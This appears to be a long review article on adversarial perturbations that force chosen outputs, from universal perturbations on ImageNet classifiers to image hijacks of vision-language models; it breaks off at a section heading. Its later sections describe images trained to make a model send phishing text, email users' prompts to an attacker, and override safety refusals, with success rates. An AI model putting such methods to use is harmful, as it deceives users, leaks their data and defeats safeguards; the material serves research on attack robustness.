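# Adversarial perturbations that force a chosen output, and how far they carry across prompts and datasets

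## What it means to train an input that forces an output

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input of a machine-learning model that alters the model's output. An attacker finds one by optimisation, using a computer to adjust the input repeatedly in the direction that brings the output closer to the desired one. The first research, from about 2013, dealt mostly with image classifiers, which give a photograph one label from a fixed list. A perturbation too faint for a person to notice could change the label. Later work turned to vision-language models (VLMs), which take a picture and a written question or instruction (the prompt) and answer in text. An attacker can aim to make all of a VLM's answers follow a rule, such as always giving the same reply or answering as if some falsehood were true.

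Such a rule, called the target behaviour, assigns an answer to every prompt that a user might type. Nobody can train on every prompt, so the attacker trains on a sample and hopes that the effect carries over to the rest. Whether the sample must be related to the behaviour depends on what the optimisation works on.

### The objective

A VLM writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before writing each token, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one, giving token *i* with logit $z_i$ the probability $e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$.

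Suppose the attacker wants the next token to be "unknown". The usual measure of how far the model is from producing it is the cross-entropy loss, which for a single target token is minus the natural logarithm of that token's probability. If the model gives "unknown" a probability of 0.1%, the loss is about 6.9, and at 90% it is about 0.1. For a longer target, the attacker averages the loss over the tokens and, at each position, gives the model the correct earlier part of the target, regardless of what the model would have written. This method, called teacher forcing, lets the attacker score a whole sentence in a single run of the model.

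A fixed text of this kind is a hard target. A soft target is the full set of probabilities over the vocabulary, and the cross-entropy becomes $-\sum_v p_v \log q_v$, where $p$ is the wanted probabilities and $q$ is the model's own. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, used soft targets to train small networks to imitate large ones. In their example, a picture of a BMW is very unlikely to be mistaken for a garbage truck, but far less likely to be mistaken for a carrot. The hard label "BMW" omits that difference. They wrote that soft targets carry "much more information per training case" than hard targets when the probabilities are well spread out.

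The whole problem then fits on one line:

$$\min_{\delta} \sum_{c \in C} L\big(M(x+\delta,\, c),\; B(c)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is the original picture, $\delta$ the perturbation, $C$ the set of training prompts, $M$ the model's output, $L$ the cross-entropy and $B(c)$ the output that the target behaviour assigns to prompt $c$. Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Image Hijacks*, stated the problem in nearly this form and named their method Behaviour Matching. Their $B$ returns logits, so it covers both sorts of target, since a hard target is the case where one token has all the probability. The attacker trains the picture while the model's weights stay fixed.

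The condition on the right is the budget, which prevents any pixel value from changing by more than $\varepsilon$. Image files usually store the brightness of each colour as a whole number from 0 to 255, so researchers write budgets as fractions of 255. A budget of 4/255 lets each value rise or fall by up to four steps, 1.6% of the range. At 1/255, each value can rise by one, fall by one or stay the same. The budget doesn't limit how many pixels change. A colour picture of 336 by 336 pixels holds 338,688 brightness values, so even with three choices for each, the space to search is very large.

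### Projected gradient descent

The standard way to search that space is projected gradient descent. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) is the usual reference. It describes an attacker who tries to raise the loss on a classifier's correct label. To force a chosen output, the attacker instead lowers the loss on the target, and the rest of the method stays the same.

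1. Add the current perturbation to the picture and run the model on it with one or more training prompts (the forward pass).
2. Compute the loss between the model's output and the target.
3. Work backwards through the network to get the gradient, which gives, for every pixel value, whether the loss would rise or fall if that value went up slightly, and how steeply.
4. Move every pixel value by a small fixed amount $\alpha$ in the direction that lowers the loss. Only the sign of the gradient matters here, not its size.
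5. Clip: return any value that has gone past the budget to the edge of the budget, and keep every value between 0 and 255.

In symbols, the update is $x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t - \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)\big)$, where $\Pi$ is the clipping. For example, suppose a pixel starts at 120, the budget is 4/255 and each step changes the pixel value by one. If the gradient's sign makes every step brighten the pixel, the value reaches 124 in four rounds. The fifth round raises it to 125 and the clipping returns it to 124, where it stays unless the gradient changes sign. A strong attack may need many rounds, and *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) mentions a maximum in the thousands.

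The third step requires white-box access, meaning the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients through them. Without the weights, an attacker has to probe the model with queries, or train the input on another model and hope it also works on the target. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) tabulates 65 studies of attacks and weaknesses, of which 16 assumed white-box access and 36 did not. White-box experiments are the right way to find out what a model's inputs can make it do, but they are weaker evidence about what an outsider could do to a commercial system.

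Finding a perturbation that works proves that the model has the weakness, but a failed search proves little. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses were similar, which suggests that other gradient methods would not do much better. However, they tested only small models that classified digits and tiny photographs, and they acknowledged that isolated better solutions could exist.

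### Pixels as a prompt

A language model first converts each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, and does all its later computation on these vectors. VLMs use this to take in images as vectors too. In LLaVA, an open model that Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, an image encoder extracts features from the picture, and a small trained layer converts them into vectors of the same length as the word vectors. In one version, described in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024), the encoder divides the picture into 576 patches, and the language model receives 576 "visual tokens" in one sequence with the text vectors.

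Newer designs are more complex. Qwen3-VL, as Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) describe it in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, produces four sequences of visual vectors, one for the language model's input and three that it adds in that model's early layers. But the language model still receives the picture only as vectors, and an attacker with the weights can follow the gradient from the answer back through those vectors to the pixels.

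The attack resembles prompt tuning, a method for adapting a language model to new tasks without retraining it. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) froze the model, put a few extra vectors in front of the embedded text, and trained only those vectors by gradient descent. The trained vectors, called a soft prompt, need not match any words. Five of them amount to 20,480 numbers, compared with 11 billion weights in the largest model tested. On a benchmark of eight language tasks, that model with a soft prompt (100 vectors by default) did as well as the same model with all its weights retrained. So trained input vectors can redirect a frozen model about as thoroughly as retraining can, at least on these tasks.

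An attacker can't use a soft prompt directly, because users and websites give a model text and pictures, not raw vectors. But Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* that changing a picture's pixels also changes the visual vectors. Training a perturbation is therefore an indirect form of prompt tuning. The attacker has hundreds of vectors to work with, compared with between one and 150 for Lester and colleagues, but much less freedom with each, because every vector must be one that the image encoder can produce from a picture within the budget.

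Words are discrete, which makes them hard to search for with gradients. The gradient may indicate that shifting the vector for "cat" slightly in some direction would lower the loss, but no word sits at the shifted point, and the nearest real word may be so far away that the gradient there is quite different. For this reason, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, considered gradient descent unlikely to work on text directly and turned to images, which are a continuous input. Lester and colleagues similarly observed that choosing real words for a prompt requires a manual search or a method that doesn't use gradients. Brightness values in the final image file are whole numbers, but the steps between them are so fine that the attacker can treat them as continuous during training and round them at the end.

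### What may be new at test time

A low loss on the training prompts shows only that the picture fits those prompts. The more interesting tests use a question held out of training, a different task (such as captioning, when the attacker trained on yes-or-no questions), a new picture to carry the perturbation, prompts or pictures from a dataset with a different style and different subjects, or a different model. Researchers call success under any of these changes "transfer", which makes it easy to read more into a result than it shows.

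In *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies*, Luo, Gu and colleagues (2024) trained pictures to make a model answer "unknown" to every prompt, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Using ten training prompts per picture, their best method made OpenFlamingo, an open VLM, reply with exactly "unknown" in 74% of tests. The rate was 98% for questions about the specific content of the picture and 34% for requests for a caption. It fell to nearly zero when they combined new prompts with new pictures. On BLIP-2, another VLM, the method succeeded in 86% of tests, but perturbations trained on BLIP-2 worked on the related InstructBLIP in only 8%. Perturbations trained on InstructBLIP worked on BLIP-2 in 6%.

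The objective explains much of this pattern. It sums over prompts, so the optimisation has to find a change that works for many prompts at once. The sum covers only one picture and one network, so the change doesn't have to work on others. An attacker can add pictures or models to the sum, as researchers did with classifiers when they trained one "universal" perturbation on many photographs, but this doesn't guarantee transfer. Strong transfer across prompts is not evidence that a change will also transfer across pictures or models, and failure on a new model doesn't weaken the evidence for transfer across prompts.

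A held-out prompt that paraphrases a training prompt is a much easier test than one that asks for something else. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar trained pictures to make Qwen3-VL name a false main object in answer to one question. The pictures also tended to work when the model was asked whether that object was present, which is close in meaning to the original question. When asked for a free description, the model generally did not present the false object as the main one.

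The studies also define success differently, which affects the attack success rate, the share of test cases that meet the criterion. Luo and colleagues required the exact target text. Carlini and colleagues, who wanted to provoke toxic language, counted any output that contained the chosen word. If the target is "unknown", then "The answer is unknown" counts as a failure under the first rule, while "The driver is unknown, but the bus is red" counts as a success under the second, even though the model has described the picture. Other studies have a person or another language model judge the output. The choice of criterion can affect the success rate more than the choice of attack. In a second experiment, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar altered 469 pictures, within 4/255, so that Qwen3-VL would see a different object, and had a language model judge the answers. Qwen3-VL confirmed that the false object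 was there in 80.6% of cases, but in only 38.2% did it also name that object as the main one and deny that the real one was present.

### Two senses of "unrelated data"

Researchers sometimes report that they trained a perturbation on data unrelated to the behaviour it forces, and this can mean two things.

It can mean that the prompts or pictures have no connection with the target. The "unknown" pictures fit this description, since a question such as how many boats are in the scene has nothing to do with the word "unknown". But every training example pairs its question with the answer "unknown", so it is not so surprising that the optimisation learns this behaviour.

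In the stronger sense, the target outputs do not display the behaviour either. Suppose the behaviour is believing that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, and a training prompt asks for the capital of the United States. A model with the false belief and a model without it both answer "Washington, D.C." Bailey and colleagues argued that the text of such answers holds too little information to train on. Soft targets add the probabilities behind each answer, which can differ slightly even when the text is identical.

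Hinton and colleagues had already shown that a network can learn from differences of this sort. They trained a small network to match a large one's probabilities on handwritten digits, after removing every 3 from the small network's training material. Of the 1,010 images of a 3 in the test set, the small network misread 133. Most of these errors occurred because its learned bias for the class "3", a constant added to that class's logit for every image, was much too low. Raising the bias reduced the errors to 14, so the network read 98.6% of the 3s correctly. It had learned about 3s from the large network's probabilities for other digits, which were slightly higher for the class "3" on some 2s than on others.

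The experiment makes the idea look somewhat better than it is, because the correction was chosen for having the best test results and the training data was still all digits. Every weight in the small network could also be adjusted, whereas an attacker can change only the pixels, each by a few brightness levels.

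## Forcing one class label with perturbations trained on unrelated photographs

The first clear answer to whether training data must be related to the forced output came from experiments on image classifiers. A classifier takes no prompt, so the target behaviour can be as simple as labelling every image "sea lion". Only the images vary, and a universal perturbation here is one fixed change that works on most of them.

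### One change for most pictures

*Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that a single perturbation can change the labels of many photographs. It tested networks that sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard dataset for image classification. The algorithm goes through a set of training pictures one at a time. If the current perturbation doesn't already change a picture's label, the algorithm computes the smallest extra change that would, adds it to the perturbation, and brings the total back within the size limit. It repeats the pass until enough of the pictures change label.

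One perturbation was trained for each of six networks, using 10,000 pictures and changing each pixel by at most 10/255. Each perturbation changed its network's labels on between 78% and 94% of 50,000 new pictures, a share known as the fooling ratio. In a separate comparison that limited the overall size of the change instead, a trained perturbation fooled one network on 85% of pictures, while random perturbations of the same size fooled it on 10%. Training on 500 pictures, or one for every two classes, was enough to fool GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new pictures.

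These attacks were untargeted, meaning any change of label counted as a success. Most of the altered pictures still received one of a few "dominant" labels that nobody had chosen.

Other researchers soon tried to make perturbations without training pictures. Mopuri, Garg and Babu (2017), in *Fast Feature Fool*, started from a random perturbation and trained it to produce the strongest possible activations, or internal responses, at many layers of the network, intending these to drown out the response to a real picture. The fooling ratios were 47% on VGG16 and 44% on VGG19, two versions of the same network design. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had reached 78% on both by training on pictures. Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018), in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, improved the method and found that even simple information about the data raised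 the fooling ratio considerably. But strong activations aren't tied to any particular label, so an attacker can't use this objective to force a chosen one.

### Aiming at a chosen label

In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (2020), Zhang, Benz and colleagues say they were the first to force a chosen label on most pictures without using the network's original training data. They trained the perturbations on other photographs, which they called proxy data.

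The perturbation starts at zero. In each of 1,000 rounds, the algorithm draws 32 training pictures at random, adds the perturbation to all of them and averages the gradients of the loss. Adam, a common optimiser that adapts its step size, then updates the perturbation. Finally, the algorithm rescales the perturbation so that its largest entry equals the budget of 10/255, whereas projected gradient descent would clip each entry separately.

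Their loss compares the logit of the target class, $z_t$, with the highest logit among the other classes:

$$L = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} z_i - z_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The optimiser treats the other logits as constants, so it works only on raising the target logit. The constant $\kappa$, set to 10, caps the lead that the loss rewards. Once the target logit leads by 10, the picture no longer affects the update, so the optimiser works only on pictures that have not reached that lead. A lead of 10 makes the target at least $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as probable as any other class. With 1,000 classes, this gives the target a probability of at least 95.7%.

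The choice of loss mattered only moderately. With "sea lion" as the target, perturbations trained with ordinary cross-entropy forced the label on 55% to 76% of pictures, depending on the network, compared with 49% to 83% for those trained with the capped loss. Cross-entropy did better on AlexNet, the oldest of the five networks.

For the main test, Zhang and colleagues chose eight target classes: sea lion, barometer, swing, pickelhaube (a spiked helmet), fig, combination lock, hand-held computer and rock python. They trained on ImageNet itself and on three proxies. COCO and Pascal VOC are collections of photographs for training object detectors, and Places365 is a collection of scenes. They then added each perturbation to ImageNet test pictures and counted how many received exactly the target label. The averages over the eight classes, in per cent, were:

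| Training pictures | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG16 | VGG19 | ResNet152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 48.6 | 59.9 | 75.0 | 71.6 | 66.3 |
| COCO | 47.2 | 59.8 | 75.1 | 68.8 | 65.7 |
| Pascal VOC | 46.9 | 58.9 | 74.7 | 68.8 | 65.2 |
| Places365 | 42.6 | 60.0 | 73.4 | 64.5 | 62.5 |

Perturbations trained on ImageNet score 64.3% on average across the networks, and those trained on the three proxy datasets score 63.3%, 62.9% and 60.6%. The result also held for four networks trained on CIFAR100, a dataset of 100 classes. On three of them, all three proxies did slightly better than CIFAR100.

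So the photographs do not have to come from the dataset the network was trained on, and they do not have to show the target class. But they are "unrelated data" only in the weaker sense, because the loss pairs every training picture with the label "sea lion". In Prompt Matching, a later method for vision-language models, the training outputs do not have to show the target behaviour at all.

### Where the choice of data still matters

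Some differences between training datasets are larger than the averages suggest. On VGG19, perturbations aimed at "fig" succeeded on 74% of pictures when trained on ImageNet, 77% on Pascal VOC, 52% on COCO and 24% on Places365. For most other combinations of class and network, success rates for the four datasets were within a few percentage points of each other. With one result for each combination, it is hard to tell whether the scenes in Places365 are poor training material for "fig" or one run went badly.

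The original data also had a clear advantage when training pictures were scarce, but unrelated photographs worked as well when there were enough of them. In the paper's supplementary material, Zhang and colleagues varied the number of training pictures for VGG16. With ten pictures from ImageNet, the perturbation forced the target label on 66% of test pictures, compared with 0.7% for ten from Places365. With 100 pictures the rates were 79% and 53%, and with 1,000 both were about 82%.

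Plain white images and Gaussian noise (random pixel values) did not work as training data. Zhang and colleagues tried both, again with "sea lion" as the target. On VGG19, the network they trained on, the resulting perturbations forced the label on 0.1% and 0.0% of test pictures respectively, compared with 72% for COCO. The perturbation trained on white images had a pattern like a sea lion's, and the network gave it that label when it was the only input, but the effect disappeared when it was added to a photograph. The perturbation trained on noise never acquired the right pattern. When it was the only input, the network labelled it "zebra", perhaps because of its stripes.

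Research on untargeted perturbations suggests that noise lacks structure useful for training. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-Box Attack*, trained on artificial jigsaw patterns instead of photographs and got competitive fooling ratios. Lee, Song and Son (2025), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, took training images from the perturbation itself, because a network can classify different parts of a perturbation as different objects. In one case, a network labelled the whole perturbation "safe" but labelled regions of it "brain coral" and "puck". They therefore added noise to the half-trained perturbation, cut out random regions, enlarged them and trained on those.

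Lee and colleagues trained perturbations on each of five networks. For four of them, at 10/255, this method had a higher fooling ratio, averaged over five networks, than a leading method trained on ImageNet. The ImageNet method was still better at fooling the network it was trained on, so the gain came from fooling the other networks. Rotating, scaling or shuffling the training images made attacks worse when the images were plain noise and better when they were cut from the perturbation. Perturbations meant only to cause errors therefore need training images with some structure, but the images don't have to be photographs. Lee and colleagues did not try to force a chosen label, so their results don't change the finding that white images and noise fail at that task.

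When the attacker does not choose a target label, the training data can influence which label the perturbation produces. In the supplement to the 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues trained untargeted perturbations on pictures of a single class. These worked nearly as well as perturbations trained on all classes, but training on a different class led to a different dominant label. A targeted loss removes this influence by fixing the label in advance.

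### Do images act as noise?

Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2020 that a universal perturbation contains the features of a class and that the pictures act as noise on top of it. This reverses the usual view of a perturbation as noise added to a picture. If they are right, the training pictures only have to provide a varied background against which the pattern must remain recognisable, and most photographs can do that.

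Their evidence comes from the logits. An ImageNet classifier computes 1,000 of them for each input, and Zhang and colleagues treat the whole list as a description of the features present. They take a photograph $a$, a perturbation $b$ and their sum $c$, run each through the network separately, and get three lists, $L_a$, $L_b$ and $L_c$. Then they compute the Pearson correlation of the sum's list with each of the others:

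$$r(L_a, L_c) = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(L_a, L_c)}{\sigma_{L_a}\,\sigma_{L_c}}$$

The correlation is 1 if the two lists rise and fall together in exact proportion, and 0 if they have no linear relation. The input that correlates more strongly with the sum counts as dominant.

To check the measure, they took 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs and added the two images in each pair together. In 445 pairs, the network gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs, and the higher correlation identified that photograph 96% of the time. In the other 555, the network gave the sum a label that neither photograph had, so this check covers fewer than half of the pairs.

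The supplement gives the results for a photograph of a lorikeet, a kind of parrot, on VGG19:

| Added to the lorikeet | Correlation of sum with photograph | Correlation of sum with added input | Label of the sum (probability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.97 | 0.21 | lorikeet (100%) |
| Universal perturbation, target "sea lion" | 0.06 | 0.95 | sea lion (100%) |
| Universal perturbation, untargeted | 0.14 | 0.84 | Yorkshire terrier (6%) |
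| Image-specific perturbation, target "sea lion" | 0.62 | 0.25 | sea lion (8%) |
| Image-specific perturbation, untargeted | 0.95 | −0.01 | macaw (50%) |

When a universal perturbation is added to the lorikeet photograph, the network's logits closely resemble its logits for the perturbation alone, and the photograph has little effect. Image-specific perturbations trained for this photograph also change the label, but the logits for those perturbations alone have little to do with the result. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such a perturbation forms features only in combination with its photograph.

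The account also explains why the "sea lion" perturbation failed on one photograph of a pineapple, which kept its label with a probability of 99.9%. The photograph was dominant, with a correlation of 0.85 against the perturbation's 0.28. It also dominated a photograph of a jeep when the two were added together. Some pictures evidently have features strong enough to resist such a perturbation.

Part of a correlation as high as 0.95 could reflect the training, which pushes one logit very high. If the other 999 logits were unrelated, a "sea lion" logit 30 standard deviations above them in both lists would still produce a correlation of about 0.47. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the untargeted perturbation reached 0.84 even though no label had a probability above about 6%. A more serious limit is that the method uses only the last step of the computation. The results show that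 the photograph has little influence on the output, but information about the lorikeet may survive in earlier layers, so the claim that its features become unrecognisable to the network goes beyond the evidence. "Noise" is also a loose word here, since actual noise was useless as training data.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had offered a geometric explanation. They computed the smallest change that would alter the label of each picture in a large set, and found that these changes shared many directions. A random perturbation built from the 100 main shared directions fooled the network on nearly 38% of new pictures, compared with 10% for an ordinary random one. The two explanations are compatible, since the shared directions may be the ones that add features of the dominant classes.

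In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) tested the idea of features in other ways, using networks that sorted pictures into ten broad classes such as "bird" and "truck". They cut targeted universal perturbations into patches and found that the patches in which a person could most easily recognise the target class worked best on their own. The universal perturbations also kept some of their effect when shifted, whereas image-specific ones fell to chance (10%) after a shift of more than eight pixels. Both findings support the view that a universal perturbation has content of its own.

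In their third experiment, they gave each training photograph a random target class, added a perturbation aimed at that class, and relabeled the photograph as that class. Only the perturbation was then related to the label. New networks trained on these photographs correctly classified 74.5% of unaltered photographs when the perturbations were image-specific, but only 23.2% when they were universal. Universal perturbations therefore do contain real features of the target class, but far fewer that a network can learn from than image-specific perturbations, which looked like noise in the correlation test. Accuracy had already dropped to 34% when each perturbation had to work on 16 pictures at once. Requiring a perturbation to work on many pictures seems to leave a few bold patterns and remove the rest.

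### Paintings, comics and chest X-rays

Zhang and colleagues' successful proxies were all photographs. Naseer, Khan and colleagues had earlier trained on about 80,000 paintings, 50,000 comics and 10,000 chest X-rays in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019). They trained a generator, a network that takes any picture and returns an altered version within the budget, rather than one fixed perturbation. The classifier under attack stays frozen and supplies the gradient. Their loss compares the classifier's logits before and after the change, so the generator learns to widen the gap. When they trained on paintings, this loss raised the fooling ratio on VGG16, a network not used in training, from 79% to 87%.

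If the attacker has the ImageNet classifier but none of its data, the subject of the pictures used to train the perturbation generator makes little difference. With perturbations limited to 10/255, a generator trained on comics fooled VGG16 on 99.8% of ImageNet photographs, the same rate as one trained on ImageNet. On ResNet152, the fooling rate was 94% after training on comics, 98% on paintings and 99% on ImageNet.

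Results were much weaker when the generators were also trained against an unrelated classifier. Naseer and colleagues trained generators against ChexNet, a network that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays, and then tested them on ImageNet classifiers. At a budget of 10/255, the generator trained on chest X-rays changed 41% of labels on VGG19 and 22% on ResNet50, while Gaussian noise changed 24% and 18%. The generator trained on comics changed 48% and 34%. The success rate of about 88% for chest X-rays in the paper's conclusion is for a budget of 32/255, at which noise alone changed 61% of labels on the same network.

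All these rates count any change of label as a success. Naseer and colleagues gave a loss for forcing a chosen class, but reported results only for untargeted attacks. Later work in this line also reports untargeted results, including *NAT* (2025), which tests generators on 41 ImageNet networks and on classifiers of birds, aircraft and cars. The results from comics and X-rays are therefore good evidence that training on unrelated pictures is enough to cause errors, but they provide little evidence about forcing a particular label.

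### Errors carry over to other networks, but the label doesn't

The difference between changing a label and forcing a chosen one is greatest when a perturbation is tested on a network it wasn't trained on. Zhang and colleagues used COCO pictures to train a "sea lion" perturbation on each of their five networks, then tested each perturbation on all five. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of pictures whose label changed, and the second is the percentage labelled "sea lion".

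| Trained on | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG16 | VGG19 | ResNet152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.5 / 49.6 | 54.8 / 0.01 | 60.4 / 0.13 | 58.7 / 0.09 | 47.0 / 0.02 |
| GoogLeNet | 53.3 / 0.02 | 75.5 / 62.1 | 50.5 / 0.17 | 48.8 / 0.14 | 34.9 / 0.34 |
| VGG16 | 53.7 / 0.03 | 41.3 / 0.02 | 93.6 / 82.9 | 83.0 / 13.7 | 36.7 / 0.01 |
| VGG19 | 53.7 / 0.02 | 39.8 / 0.02 | 83.4 / 44.5 | 92.5 / 75.6 | 35.4 / 0.01 |
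| ResNet152 | 54.5 / 0.03 | 42.4 / 0.07 | 55.1 / 1.63 | 55.1 / 1.05 | 80.5 / 70.2 |

On networks they weren't trained on, the perturbations still changed between 35% and 83% of labels. But except between VGG16 and VGG19, they produced the target label, "sea lion", in at most 1.6% of cases, and most of the results were below the 0.1% expected from picking one of the 1,000 labels at random. The target label carried over from VGG19 to VGG16 in 45% of cases and from VGG16 to VGG19 in 14%.

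This limits the claim that a universal perturbation contains the features of a sea lion. People can make out sea-lion-like patterns in the perturbations, but other networks don't respond to them as they would to a sea lion. The features are largely specific to one network or one family of networks. Park and colleagues likewise found that universal perturbations produced the target label on new networks less often than image-specific ones did. Causing just any error requires much less agreement between networks, because the perturbation only has to push a picture out of its class.

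Later researchers made targeted transfer easier, mainly with other kinds of attack. According to *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023), work from 2021 found that researchers had overestimated the difficulty because they stopped attacks after a few rounds, and that simply raising the target's logit helped a lot. Neither point explains much of the table above, since Zhang and colleagues ran 1,000 rounds and raised the target's logit. However, their cap may have stopped the optimisation before it found patterns that other networks share.

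Two recent papers suggest more promising changes. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, varied the network's weights as well as the data during training, and their universal perturbations worked better on new pictures and new networks. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review with its own benchmark, found that targeted attacks carry over better when they steer the features in a network's middle layers instead of its final logits, because different network designs have more in common in those layers. But one of the targeted methods it tested still worked best on networks similar in design to the one it was trained on, as with VGG16 and VGG19.

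## One image that forces a fixed reply to any question

The experiments on classifiers varied only the photographs. With a vision-language model, an attacker can keep one picture while the user's text varies. The simplest behaviour to force is the same reply to whatever the user types. Bailey and colleagues measured how often a picture trained to force a fixed reply does so with new instructions. They also tried two harder targets: making the model copy the user's text into a template, and making it comply with requests it was trained to refuse for safety reasons.

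### Forced texts before Behaviour Matching

Two other groups made models output fixed texts in 2023, but neither measured success over a range of prompts. In *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) trained pictures and sound recordings against two open models, LLaVA and PandaGPT. In one example, PandaGPT replied with a phishing message when the user asked it to describe a recording. They first tried adding the instruction openly to the picture or recording, then considered matching the input's vectors to those of the written instruction. Neither approach worked, so they instead trained the input to make the model produce the chosen text, using cross-entropy and teacher forcing.

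Some of the texts that Bagdasaryan and colleagues forced were themselves instructions. The picture made the model say in its first reply that it would always follow some rule, such as talking like a pirate. A chatbot processes the whole conversation again before each new reply, so this statement kept influencing its answers over several questions, although the perturbation only had to force the first reply. In all the examples, the user's first question was a plain request to describe the picture or the sound. Bagdasaryan and colleagues put no limit on the size of the perturbation and presented examples without success rates.

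In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, Schlarmann and Hein (2023) trained a separate, very small perturbation for each photograph to make OpenFlamingo produce a chosen caption. They counted a success when the output contained the whole target caption. With 500 training steps and a perturbation limit of 1/255, "Please reset your password" succeeded on 52% of photographs, but an eight-word sentence about the side effects of vaccination succeeded on only 4%. At 4/255, the rates were 100% and 84%.

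In a test on 100 photographs at 1/255, more steps also raised the success rate, from 12% after 100 steps to 56% after 500 and 83% after 5,000. Ten steps were enough to damage the captions badly when any wrong caption would do. As with classifiers, forcing a particular output is much harder than causing an error. The prompt was the same in training and testing, so these rates don't measure transfer to new prompts.

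### How Behaviour Matching works

Behaviour Matching uses projected gradient descent to minimise the total loss over many training prompts. The target behaviour determines the text the model should write for each prompt. This text is the same for every prompt when the target is a fixed reply, but depends on the prompt when the target is copying. Bailey and colleagues trained the image on these texts with teacher forcing and kept the version that did best on validation prompts. They rounded every pixel value to a whole number so the result is an ordinary image file.

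The prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of 52,000 instructions with answers generated by an OpenAI language model. Bailey and colleagues kept the instructions and replaced the answers with their own targets. They set aside 100 instructions for validation and 1,000 for the final test. Training took up to 12 hours on one graphics processor. The model was a version of LLaVA that joins CLIP, a widely used image encoder, to a LLaMA-2 chat model with 13 billion weights.

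### Three targets and their training data

The three targets need different amounts of related data.

The fixed reply was a sentence inviting the user to download a guide from a malicious website. Alpaca's instructions are unrelated to this reply, and the attacker doesn't have to collect special data. But the training outputs display the behaviour, so the data are unrelated only in the weaker sense, as with the "sea lion" perturbations.

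In the copying task, the model had to write a command that would email the user's text to the attacker. The command is a fixed template with the user's prompt inserted as the message. Ordinary instructions work as prompts here too, because any text can be copied. The training outputs again show the full behaviour, but they now differ from prompt to prompt.

Of the three targets, only the safety override needed prompts chosen for their subject. Bailey and colleagues took requests for harmful content from AdvBench, a standard test set, and paired each with the opening words of a compliant reply, because a model that begins by agreeing often goes on to comply. Ideally, they wanted the reply the language model would have given without its safety training, but an attacker may not have that version of the model to copy from.

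None of these targets therefore shows that an attacker can train on outputs in which the behaviour is absent. Bailey and colleagues used soft targets to show this, in a variant called Prompt Matching.

### Success on new instructions

The criteria for success also differed. The constant reply had to match the target exactly, apart from spaces at the beginning or end. For copying, the command had to be correct to the letter and the message had to include the user's whole prompt, though it could contain other words as well. For the safety override, Bailey and colleagues read the replies to 100 held-out requests and judged whether the model had made a reasonable effort to comply. Their results, in per cent, were:

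| Limit on the perturbation | Constant reply | Copying | Safety override |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2/255 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 4/255 | 94 | 80 | 76 |
| 8/255 | 99 | 73 | 92 |
| 16/255 | 99 | 90 | 92 |
| 32/255 | 100 | 96 | 90 |
| No limit | 100 | 100 | 64 |
| Unaltered picture | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Trained text suffix, no picture | 13.5 | 0 | 82 |

When each pixel value could change by at most 4/255, which is hard to see, one image forced the exact sentence in reply to 94% of 1,000 new instructions, but at a limit of 2/255 the attack never succeeded. The drop may be less sharp than it looks, because exact-match scoring treats a reply with one wrong word the same as a normal answer. Rounding also matters more at smaller limits, since 2/255 allows only five levels for each pixel value.

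Schlarmann and Hein had forced a model to output a short text for half of their photographs with a perturbation budget of only 1/255. They used a different model and a looser criterion, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, the difference is what one would expect if an image needs a larger budget to work with thousands of prompts than with one.

The held-out instructions came from the same collection as the training instructions, so the experiment tests transfer to new prompts but not to a new dataset. Alpaca's instructions are also mostly text tasks, such as writing or explaining something. Users who show a model a picture often ask about it, and the experiment doesn't measure how well the perturbation works on those questions.

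Other starting pictures worked about as well. Bailey and colleagues took five random ImageNet photographs and trained a separate perturbation for each at 32/255. Each perturbation was again meant to make the model copy the user's text, this time between randomly chosen dictionary words. The average success rate was 90%, with a standard deviation of two percentage points, so the method doesn't depend on a natural-looking template either.

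### Why copying is harder

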